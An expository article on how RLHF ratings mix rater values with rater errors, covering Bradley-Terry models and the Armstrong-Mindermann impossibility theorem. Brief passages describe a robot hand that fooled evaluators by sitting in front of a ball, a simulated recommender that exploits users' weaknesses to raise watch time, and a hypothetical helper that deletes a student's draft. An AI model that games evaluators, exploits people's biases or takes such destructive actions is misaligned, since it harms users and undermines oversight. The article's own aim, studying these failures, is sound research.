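# Separating Rater Values from Rater Errors in Human Feedback for AI Training

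## What a human rating is made of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Usually, a rater (also called an annotator or labeler) reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these marks to adjust the system. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, because people can often recognize the better answer without being able to define what makes it better. RLHF became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT.

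A rating is any recorded judgment by a rater, whether a choice or a score. It depends on what the rater cares about, what the rater believes, and how carefully the rater read and reasoned. A developer who wants to serve people has reason to follow their values and correct their mistakes, but ordinary training data do not distinguish the two.

### From ratings to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, describes the method that later work treats as standard. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers to prompts, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model,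 a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

That last stage ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. In this stage, both the good and bad judgments in the earlier ratings influence training through the reward model, on prompts that perhaps no rater has read.

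RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition September 2026) describes it alongside fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. AI models also make many of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert reports that academic research finds these AI comparisons about as useful as human ones, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

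Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. Training also tends to discard how strongly the rater preferred it. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, raters recorded each preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets

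$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

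The formula assumes that a single number captures how good an answer is, and that the gap between two such numbers determines how often people choose one answer over the other. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it also implies that preferences are transitive (anyone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C) and that it makes no difference who the rater is. Real ratings often violate these assumptions, and few defenders of the model would deny it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, describes the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not claim that human values are literally single numbers.

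### Four raters and a lease

Suppose a tenant asks whether a clause in her lease allows her to leave early, and it does. Answer A says so in two sentences and gives the notice period. Answer B is a page long, has headings, sounds certain, and wrongly concludes that she must pay until the end of the term. Four raters compare the answers, and all choose B.

Ines believes B is right. Karl misread A and thinks it tells the tenant to stop paying rent. Maya knows B is wrong, but she values thoroughness, so she rates it higher for the effort. Tom has no view about leases or answers and clicks the button nearest his cursor.

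The dataset now records B over A four times. If the two answers start with equal scores, each entry adds the same penalty (about 0.69) and has the same effect on the scores, raising B's and lowering A's. If eight raters in ten choose B, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.4 points in B's favor, whether those eight are like Ines or like Maya.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions about raters under which the formula holds exactly. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each rater adds a personal deviation to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the two deviations follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero. The paper calls the deviation "bias", and it has to include the false belief,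 the misreading, the taste and the stray click that set our four raters apart. This is an odd description of Maya, since it implies that B has a true score which her love of thoroughness distorts.

Centering the curve at zero assumes that deviations favor A as often as B, and such deviations cancel out over many raters. But length and confidence probably sway most raters in the same direction (Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data). A bias that most raters share does not cancel out, and it becomes part of the fitted score, where it looks like quality. A good fit also doesn't show where the variation came from, because the same formula follows, as Sun and colleagues note, if the scores are fixed and chance enters only in the comparison. An impossibility theorem shows that choices alone, however many, cannot separate values from errors.

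Four raters is a lot for one pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most of the InstructGPT comparisons. In practice, the developer would see only one rater's mark, such as Ines's or Tom's.

### Value, error and the informed preference

The value component of a rating is the part that comes from what the rater cares about, including their tastes. The error component is the part that comes from a false belief, faulty reasoning, a misreading or a slip. The informed preference is the rating the rater would give with the relevant facts and enough time to think.

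| Rater | Value component | Error component | Informed preference | What the label calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | wants the right answer | believes that B is right | A | give her the facts and ask again |
| Karl | wants the right answer | misread A | A | show him A again |
| Maya | prizes thoroughness | none | B | weigh it as a preference |
| Tom | none | none | none yet | leave it out |

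Ines's rating shows why "component" is a better word than "type". It contains a good value, the wish that the tenant should get a right answer, and a mistaken belief that misdirects that value. A developer who discards the rating loses both. Tom's click contains neither a value to follow nor a belief to correct. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for non-attitudes before they combine any ratings.

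The classification in Maya's row is less certain than it looks. Raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have to guess what the asker wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may guess wrong. Maya's rating expresses a taste if she chose B because she herself likes long answers, but if she chose it because she thinks tenants do, she has made a factual claim that could be false. Her taste might also rest on a belief, such as that people who write at length have usually checked their work.

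Values that rest on beliefs are common outside AI as well. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether a machine that serves him should help him smoke or help him do what he would want if he knew better. The second option would follow his informed preference, but having a term for it does not show that it is the right option, and the term refers to a judgment he has not yet made.

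### Three standards for calling a rating an error

A rating can only be mistaken relative to some standard, and there are at least three candidates: the rater's own considered judgment, an external fact, and the developer's instructions. These standards lead to different verdicts on the lease.

If the standard is the rater's considered judgment, a rating is an error when the rater would withdraw it after learning the facts and thinking again. Ines and Karl made errors, because they would withdraw their ratings. Maya would keep hers, and Tom has nothing to withdraw. This standard defers most to the rater. Awkwardly, if Ines read the clause carefully and still trusted B, her rating would not be an error.

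By the standard of external fact, Maya has plainly made an error. The lease allows the tenant to leave and B denies it, so anyone who marks B as the right answer is wrong, whatever they would say on reflection. Her label is therefore false if the developer reads it as a report on which answer is correct, but true if the developer reads it as a report on which answer she prefers, because the lease has no bearing on her preference. External facts also can't settle every comparison, such as whether a brisk answer is better than a gentle one when both are accurate.

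Whether a rating is correct can depend on the developer's instructions. All four ratings, including Tom's random click, are correct under the instruction "Reward full explanations" and wrong under "Put accuracy first." Instructions can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because those were what the team really cared about. A rater with Maya's tastes might have followed the instructions in one phase and broken them in the other without changing her preferences.

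Raters can also follow their instructions and still help produce answers that few people would want. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty, and the resulting model hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote about unpredictable factors and listed several outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters tended to reward hedging and that the reward model picked this up. If so, the raters may have correctly applied a faulty standard that the developer had set.

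According to Lambert, it is an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Developers try to narrow the gap between the two in advance. OpenAI, for example, chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of their labelers and also to their own, as the researchers who wrote the instructions. Whether developers are entitled to set the standard is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles, in one of which raters extend the designers' own judgments.

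### Why disagreement is a poor measure of error

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose both answers about the lease are correct, but one is two lines long and the other is two pages. Maya picks the long one, and a colleague who likes to get to the point picks the short one. Neither has misread anything, and neither would change her mind after a week's reflection. Researchers call this human label variation, which means that raters give different labels, each for a valid reason. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) contrasts it with annotation error, which comes from things like misunderstood instructions, carelessness or a faulty interface. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce those errors. They do little to resolve disagreements like the one between Maya and her colleague, and Xu and colleagues think they should not be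 used for that purpose.

Raters often disagree. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. This may not reflect carelessness, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other at about the same rate in an earlier project on summaries. Xu and colleagues also report an analysis by Zhang and others of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The exact share should be treated with some caution because it depends on which reasons one counts as valid, and therefore on the choice between standards.

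If disagreement came only from random slips, a clear majority should emerge as more raters judge each item. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes an earlier test of this by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. They used natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and which looks about as objective as language tasks get. The disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings.

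Agreement is also an unreliable sign that raters are right. All four raters of the lease chose the wrong answer, and checking their labels for consistency would not have caught the mistake. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and keeps subjective differences. That is a sensible filter for some slips, but all four lease labels would pass it because none of them contradicts another.

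In a well-known case of shared error, human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts that they sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rated it highly. The evaluators wanted the ball grasped, so their values weren't at fault. But anyone watching from the same angle could be fooled in the same way, so a second and a third evaluator might only have confirmed the first one's mistake.

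Confident writing can make a bad answer look good to a rater. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people took advice from assistants of differing quality. Those who got no feedback on whether the advice had been right relied on bad assistants as readily as on good ones. A rater who picks a response and never learns whether it was right is in much the same position. Participants' explicit judgments distinguished good assistants from bad ones somewhat better than their behavior did. Even without feedback, they rated the unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive. But their estimates of how often an assistant had been wrong tracked its quality only when feedback had confirmed the errors.

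## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

The lease ratings were easy to sort because the example included each rater's reasons, which real datasets mostly lack. Without those reasons or some further assumptions, even someone who watched Ines rate ten thousand answers could not tell that she cares about accuracy and falls for confident prose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behavior is enough to separate values from errors without such assumptions. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what people want from what they do, and they do not discuss ratings of AI outputs.

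An example from their appendix illustrates the problem. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In the first case she wants to win the hand and in the second she wants to lose it, but she calls in both because her beliefs about Bob's cards also differ.

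An observer could wait for a hand in which Alice knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would settle the matter in practice, but only because observers already assume a great deal about how people's wants and knowledge lead to action. The theorem applies when observers make no such assumptions.

### The planner, the reward and a one-line proof

The reward $R$ stands for what a person wants. It gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The policy $\pi$ is the person's behavior, a complete list of what they would do in each situation. Between them sits the planner $p$, a rule that takes in a reward and returns a policy. All of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and false belief goes into the planner. To explain someone is to propose a pair $(p, R)$, and the pair is compatible with the behavior if

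$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly. The observer would then learn nothing from watching more, so a shortage of data can't explain any ambiguity that remains.

The theorem states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward, including $R$. For example, if Ines's planner makes her click B whatever she wants, her behavior perfectly fits both the hypothesis that she wants tenants to lose money and the opposite hypothesis. The behavior hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that can produce $\pi$ will produce it for some reward.

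The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it is interesting because it rules out separating Ines's wants from her errors using her clicks alone. In a statistical version of the problem, an observer calculates how probable her clicks are under a hypothesis about her wants by averaging over the planners she might have, weighted by how plausible each one is. Her clicks do not supply those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

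Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless, such as the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), fixing the reward of a single reference action is enough to make the best-fitting reward unique. This works only because the Bradley-Terry formula already fixes the planner, the rule that links rewards to choices. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes two usual remedies when several rewards fit the data: collecting more feedback or assuming more about it. More feedback of the same kind does not help separate values from errors.

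### Three explanations that fit everything

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs, so called because anyone can construct them mechanically from the behavior, without learning anything about the person. They use a reward $R_\pi$ that pays 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. They also use a greedy planner $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner $-p_g$, which takes the action with the lowest. Applied to Ines, the pairs look like this:

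| Pair | What Ines wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: $(p_\pi, 0)$ | nothing | by a fixed rule that ignores her wants | none, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy planner: $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | to click exactly what she clicks | she picks what she wants most | none |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward: $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | to avoid exactly what she clicks | she picks what she wants least | every click |

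None of these is a believable account of a person, but each predicts every click correctly. Still, a developer who trains on uncorrected ratings and treats whatever raters tend to choose as what the raters want is assuming something close to the greedy pair.

The anti-greedy pair comes from negating both parts of an explanation, which can be done with any explanation. If $(p, R)$ fits the behavior, then so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the opposite and chooses against what they want. Any sensible account of Ines therefore has a reversed version that fits her clicks equally well.

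### What acting on the wrong explanation can cost

A system that acts for someone without knowing their reward can do badly. One measure of this is regret, the reward the person loses because the system followed its policy instead of the best one for them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a machine's reward signal might be corrupt in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to planners, treating the person's irrationality as the corruption.

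The proof again relies on mirror images, pairing every possible reward function with its reverse. If true rewards run from 0 to 1 at each step, the reverse gives 1 minus the original reward. When the corruption is reversed too, the machine receives the same signal in both cases and so behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, a policy that earns 90 points under one reward function earns 10 under its reverse. If the best policy for each would have earned 100, the machine risks a regret of 90. It can reduce its worst-case regret to 50 by aiming for 50 points under both, but it cannot reduce it further.

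This claim concerns the worst case and gives no reason to think that case is likely. Everitt and colleagues found the claim unsurprising, since a signal that may be corrupt in any way has no real connection to the truth. NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and made its reviews public (NeurIPS, 2018). One reviewer thought that their version added little to the earlier theorem and that the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

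### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face data that many theories fit. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but the simple curves usually predict the eleventh point better. The natural reply to the theorem is therefore to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

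Their argument begins with a lower limit on the complexity of compatible pairs. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the behavior. This step takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The degenerate pairs are almost exactly at this limit. The indifferent pair, for example, is the program for the behavior with "ignore the reward" added, together with a reward of zero.

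They argue that a believable pair needs more information, because it has to specify which parts of the behavior are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A believable account would have to state how strong the anchoring effect is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If what people consider a mistake depends on their culture and the last argument they heard, then a believable pair contains information that is not in the behavior, and a preference for simplicity will count against it.

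Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that parts of this argument are only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every rival is enormously long. They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which basic steps like reversing a sign are short, but "reasonable" has no generally accepted definition. They also have no formal definition of a believable pair (a definition would nearly solve the original problem), so they only conjecture that such a pair is highly complex. Counting running time as well as program length does not make simplicity a workable criterion, because the indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the behavior itself.

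One objection to the conjecture is that the complexity of a believable pair matters only relative to that of human behavior, which is also complicated. If brains work by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the behavior might already contain the believable pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program and add their own instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite past failures to find a simple recipe for human values, but these do not rule out this possibility, because such a recipe could exist without anyone having found it.

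Even so, the mirror image remains, though describing it takes two extra minus signs. Under the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting odds. If the minus signs add ten bits, the mirror image starts out about a thousand times less likely. But the added length depends on the notation, and in a language built around finding minimums, the other pair could be the longer one. It would be strange if the choice of programming language determined whether we conclude that people want what they pursue.

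Machine learning also favors simplicity through regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* is Armstrong's informal version of the argument. When the AI Alignment Forum reposted it, Rohin Shah added a note that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought the result suggested, but did not prove, that regularization would fail too.

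### The same ambiguity in a single rating

Carrying the theorem over to ratings takes a step that Armstrong and Mindermann do not take themselves. Let the reward be the values $u_A$ and $u_B$ that a rater places on two answers, and let the planner be the rule that turns those values into a chance of choosing A. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such rule. Adding a multiplier $\beta$ for how the rater's choices respond to their values turns it into a family of rules:

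$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(u_A - u_B)$$

Suppose a rater sees the same kind of comparison many times and chooses A 27% of the time. The logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, so $\beta(u_A - u_B) \approx -1$. This result fits a rater who values B one point more than A and usually picks it ($\beta = 1$), but it fits equally well a rater who values A one point more and systematically misjudges which answer is which ($\beta = -1$).

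Collecting more ratings only makes the 27% estimate more precise. The margin of error is about nine percentage points with a hundred ratings and under one with ten thousand, but the two accounts still fit the data equally well. More pairs of answers don't help either, because reversing the signs of $\beta$ and every value together leaves all the predictions unchanged. A developer who assumes $\beta = 1$ when the truth is $\beta = -1$ will train a system to prefer the answer the rater values less.

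A rater who gets everything backwards is hard to believe in. A more realistic error is a pull toward one answer that has nothing to do with its value, such as the pull of confident prose on Ines. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this pull to the formula as a separate term, which he calls a default, and treats $\beta$ as a measure of attention that can be weak but never negative. Each of the following accounts gives the same 27%:

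| Default | $\beta$ | $u_A - u_B$ | The rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | values B somewhat more |
| 0 | 0.25 | −4 | values B far more but hardly notices the difference |
| −3 | 1 | +2 | values A more, but B's confident style wins |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | values A more and chooses backwards |

Xing's assumption excludes the last row. If the default is also zero, the rater must value B more, and only the size of the gap remains unknown, because the choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap. An even split between A and B might then mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way the rater did not notice. But Xing shows that if the default can vary, any values fit any choice probabilities. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but with a plausible planner. Pooling the choices of many raters leaves the same ambiguity.

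Information from outside the choices can help separate values from errors. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true gap in each comparison and could estimate each person's $\beta$, which ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Experimenters cannot set the true gap between a brisk answer and a gentle one in this way.

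### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers every mathematically possible planner, including ones that no human brain could resemble. In practice, people infer each other's wants fairly well. They can usually tell whether a friend dislikes a restaurant or misread the menu, and they often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem seems to make this impossible, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

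Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people must rely on something besides observation. They call it a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. On their account, people agree because they share such assumptions. That seems right, but agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. People who share a wrong assumption can make the same mistakes about others, just as raters who saw the same camera angle made the same mistakes about the robot hand.

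A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious assumptions might be enough to separate values from errors. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this observation alone ruled out explanations in which people want the opposite of what they do, and that further tests of the same kind would remove most of the other dangerous ones. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong reward is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, often simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all in effect means writing out the right answer by hand.

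Both have a point, but the difference between them matters for ratings. The sandwich test is a good reason to dismiss $\beta = -1$, but it does not help with the third row of the table, where a rater's choices are sensible on the whole but one feature of an answer pulls them the wrong way. The errors that worry developers are mostly of this kind. To call the pull of a confident style an error, someone has to decide that the rater does not value that style. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper contains no human experiments, and it gives no estimate of how often real ratings are ambiguous in this way.

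How much an observer can learn depends heavily on the assumed planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks toward zero, the observer can identify the best action in each situation but nothing more about what the person wants. Assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational lets the observer estimate the whole reward with a guaranteed limit on the error. A Boltzmann-rational person is more likely to choose an option the more they value it, according to a fixed formula, which is Bradley-Terry when there are two options. Irrational behavior can also be informative. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), some short-sighted people reveal more about their goals because their behavior varies more with those goals, provided the learner models the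 short-sightedness correctly. Such models add known biases or the person's beliefs to the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers should look for the smallest set of normative assumptions needed to infer the rest from data, and they say the theorem is "no reason for despair". These assumptions can be hard to notice. In a later talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an item. The programmer says the item is obviously not clickbait and patches the bug. In Armstrong's view there was no objective bug, and the programmer has put their own values into the system. He added that this usually works because people's values tend to be similar.

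### Knowing the errors without the values

An obvious response to the theorem is to learn how people go wrong, correct for it, and infer what they want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that completing only the first step is dangerous. An AI system that knows only how people go wrong can achieve its objective by exploiting their mistakes, whereas one that knows only what they want has to offer them some of it to get their cooperation.

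They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day for each user and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Every video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that appeal to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The better a video matches a user on both sets of features, the more likely the user is to finish it, but the user benefits only from a match with their preferences. A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with about 46% for a system that chose the videos that best matched their preferences.

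The results were reversed for users. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, users averaged about −2.4 per video under the system with full knowledge and about +3 under the system that served their preferences. Among the recommenders that pursued completed views, the one that began with knowledge of preferences alone did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses. The one that began with knowledge of the weaknesses did the most harm at first and became less harmful as it learned what users liked.

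The simulation is a toy model, and Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas that produce these numbers. They also made preferences and irrationalities equally powerful, which may not be true of real people. The harm depends on the recommender's goal as much as on its information about users, since exploiting users' weaknesses would not help a recommender built to please them. But RLHF doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because it trains models to produce what raters choose, whether their reasons are good or bad.

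Gorman and Armstrong advise developers to teach an AI system human values directly, rather than have it learn people's biases first and then deduce their values from behavior. Behavior alone can't reveal those values, so people have to supply normative assumptions, which Gorman and Armstrong compare to labeled examples. Developers who want to correct raters' errors can follow this advice only in part, because they also need to know what the errors are.

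## Which added assumptions make separation possible

Researchers cannot separate values from errors using choices alone, but they often can if they add assumptions. Some assume they know how people err. Others assume they know what people want on certain tasks, or what a rater believed when choosing. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the method will usually return an answer even when one is.

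### Bets on which answer is right

The problem predates machine learning. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if someone's choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can describe those choices using probabilities for each possible state of the world, which represent the person's beliefs, and utilities for each outcome, which represent their values.

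For example, suppose a developer offers Ines a choice between $20 if answer A is right about the lease and $20 if answer B is right. The prize is the same, so neither her wish for money nor her taste in prose gives her a reason to prefer one bet. If she bets on B, she must think B is more likely to be right. The developer can then offer her a choice between $20 if B is right and $20 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when 80 of the balls are red, her probability that B is right is 80%. Once the developer knows her probabilities, her choices among uncertain outcomes show how much she values each outcome.

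This works only if $20 is worth the same to her whichever answer turns out to be right. Betting on B is better for her when

$$p_B\,u_B > p_A\,u_A$$

where $p$ is her probability that an answer is right and $u$ is what the $20 would be worth to her in that case. Her choice reveals which probability is larger only if the two $u$'s are equal. A football fan who won't bet against her own team may expect it to win, or she may hate the thought of profiting from its defeat.

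An ordinary rating is much less informative than a bet, because a rater who picks response B is choosing its claims, length and tone together.

The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin used similar reasoning in 2008 to argue that people's mistakes are systematic and that behavior can reveal them. For example, a gambler who has just watched a fair coin land heads five times might choose a bet that pays $9 on tails over one that pays $10 on heads. Heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, so her choice is a mistake if she cares only about money, but not if she enjoys betting on tails. We can therefore identify an error from her choice only if we know the odds and assume something about her values. On questions of fact, a developer could run a similar test by paying raters for correct answers.

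### Biases known in advance

Observers who know how people tend to go wrong can build those tendencies into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person now prefers the larger sum, though by the thirtieth day they will prefer the $100.

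Their main example is a person who chooses where to eat on three occasions. She goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, which suggests that she prefers donuts. But on her way to the café she takes a longer route that avoids passing a donut shop, as she might if she knew she would give in to temptation when close to one. Evans and colleagues compare many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and random noise by how well each predicts her routes, and infer a 59% probability that she prefers the café. When they leave temptation out of the model, they infer that she prefers donuts and attribute the detour to noise.

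Evans and colleagues also showed the three routes to 50 people, and 54% of them said she preferred the café. They call this a majority, but the margin of error is seven points, so an even split is quite possible. They themselves want alternatives to using human judgment as the standard.

In another experiment, participants were not told whether the walker knew which places were open. Many then explained the detour differently, saying she was heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences were more common than ones based on temptation. A single walk fits all of these explanations, so the model can only assign each a probability.

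The model also contains a value judgment. It defines the walker's preferences as what she would choose if delay made no difference, so the pull of a nearby donut counts as a bias. Someone who thinks immediate pleasure is a good reason to eat a donut could accept the same routes and formula and still say that she wants donuts.

Optimism, like short-sightedness, can reveal information about a person's values if the observer models it correctly. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

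A wrong assumption about the bias can cause harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

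### Biases learned on tasks with a known goal

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the planner from data instead of guessing the bias. They had to assume a person plans the same way on similar tasks. That assumption alone does not rule out the mirror-image explanation, so they tried two versions of a second one. In one version, the observer knows what the person wants on some of the tasks. In the other, the person is reasonably good at getting what they want.

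With known goals, Shah and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict a simulated agent's moves from the agent's goal and the layout of a small grid. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the goals that would make it predict the agent's moves on new grids. The agents stood in for people and had biases such as overconfidence, excessive caution and short-sightedness.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than a standard exact algorithm, and this hurt the estimates far more than learning the bias helped them. Even when some goals were known, an exact model of roughly rational behavior usually worked better, despite being slightly wrong about the agents. This partly reflects the networks of 2019, and better ones might change the result. Shah and colleagues concluded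 that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

The equivalent for ratings would be a set of questions where the developer has told raters to choose the correct answer and already knows what it is. The developer could measure how strongly confident prose misleads raters on these questions and subtract that effect from their ratings on other questions. This requires the effect to be the same on both sets. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases on different kinds of task. And even if confidence sways raters equally in an answer about leases and in a eulogy, it may mislead them about the lease but be part of what they want in the eulogy.

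### Raters who cannot see everything

Models of ratings can start from an assumption about how well a rater can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, given gaps in knowledge, limited resources and biases. In a setting where ratings were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

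A developer can make this kind of adjustment by lowering $\beta$, which measures how strongly choices depend on values, on comparisons that raters can't easily check. The developer then expects more random mistakes on a technical proof than on a birthday message. But a low $\beta$ only explains choices that are closer to an even split. To explain why most raters choose the same wrong answer, a developer needs to know what they believed.

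Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who see only part of what an AI system did. A rater looks at two records of the system's work, considers what might have happened in each case, and compares the average values:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first chosen})}{P(\text{second chosen})} = \beta\,\big(E_{\text{first}}[G] - E_{\text{second}}[G]\big)$$

Here $G$ is how good the actual work was by the rater's own values, and $E$ is an average weighted by the rater's beliefs about what happened. If the rater sees everything, the formula reduces to the usual one.

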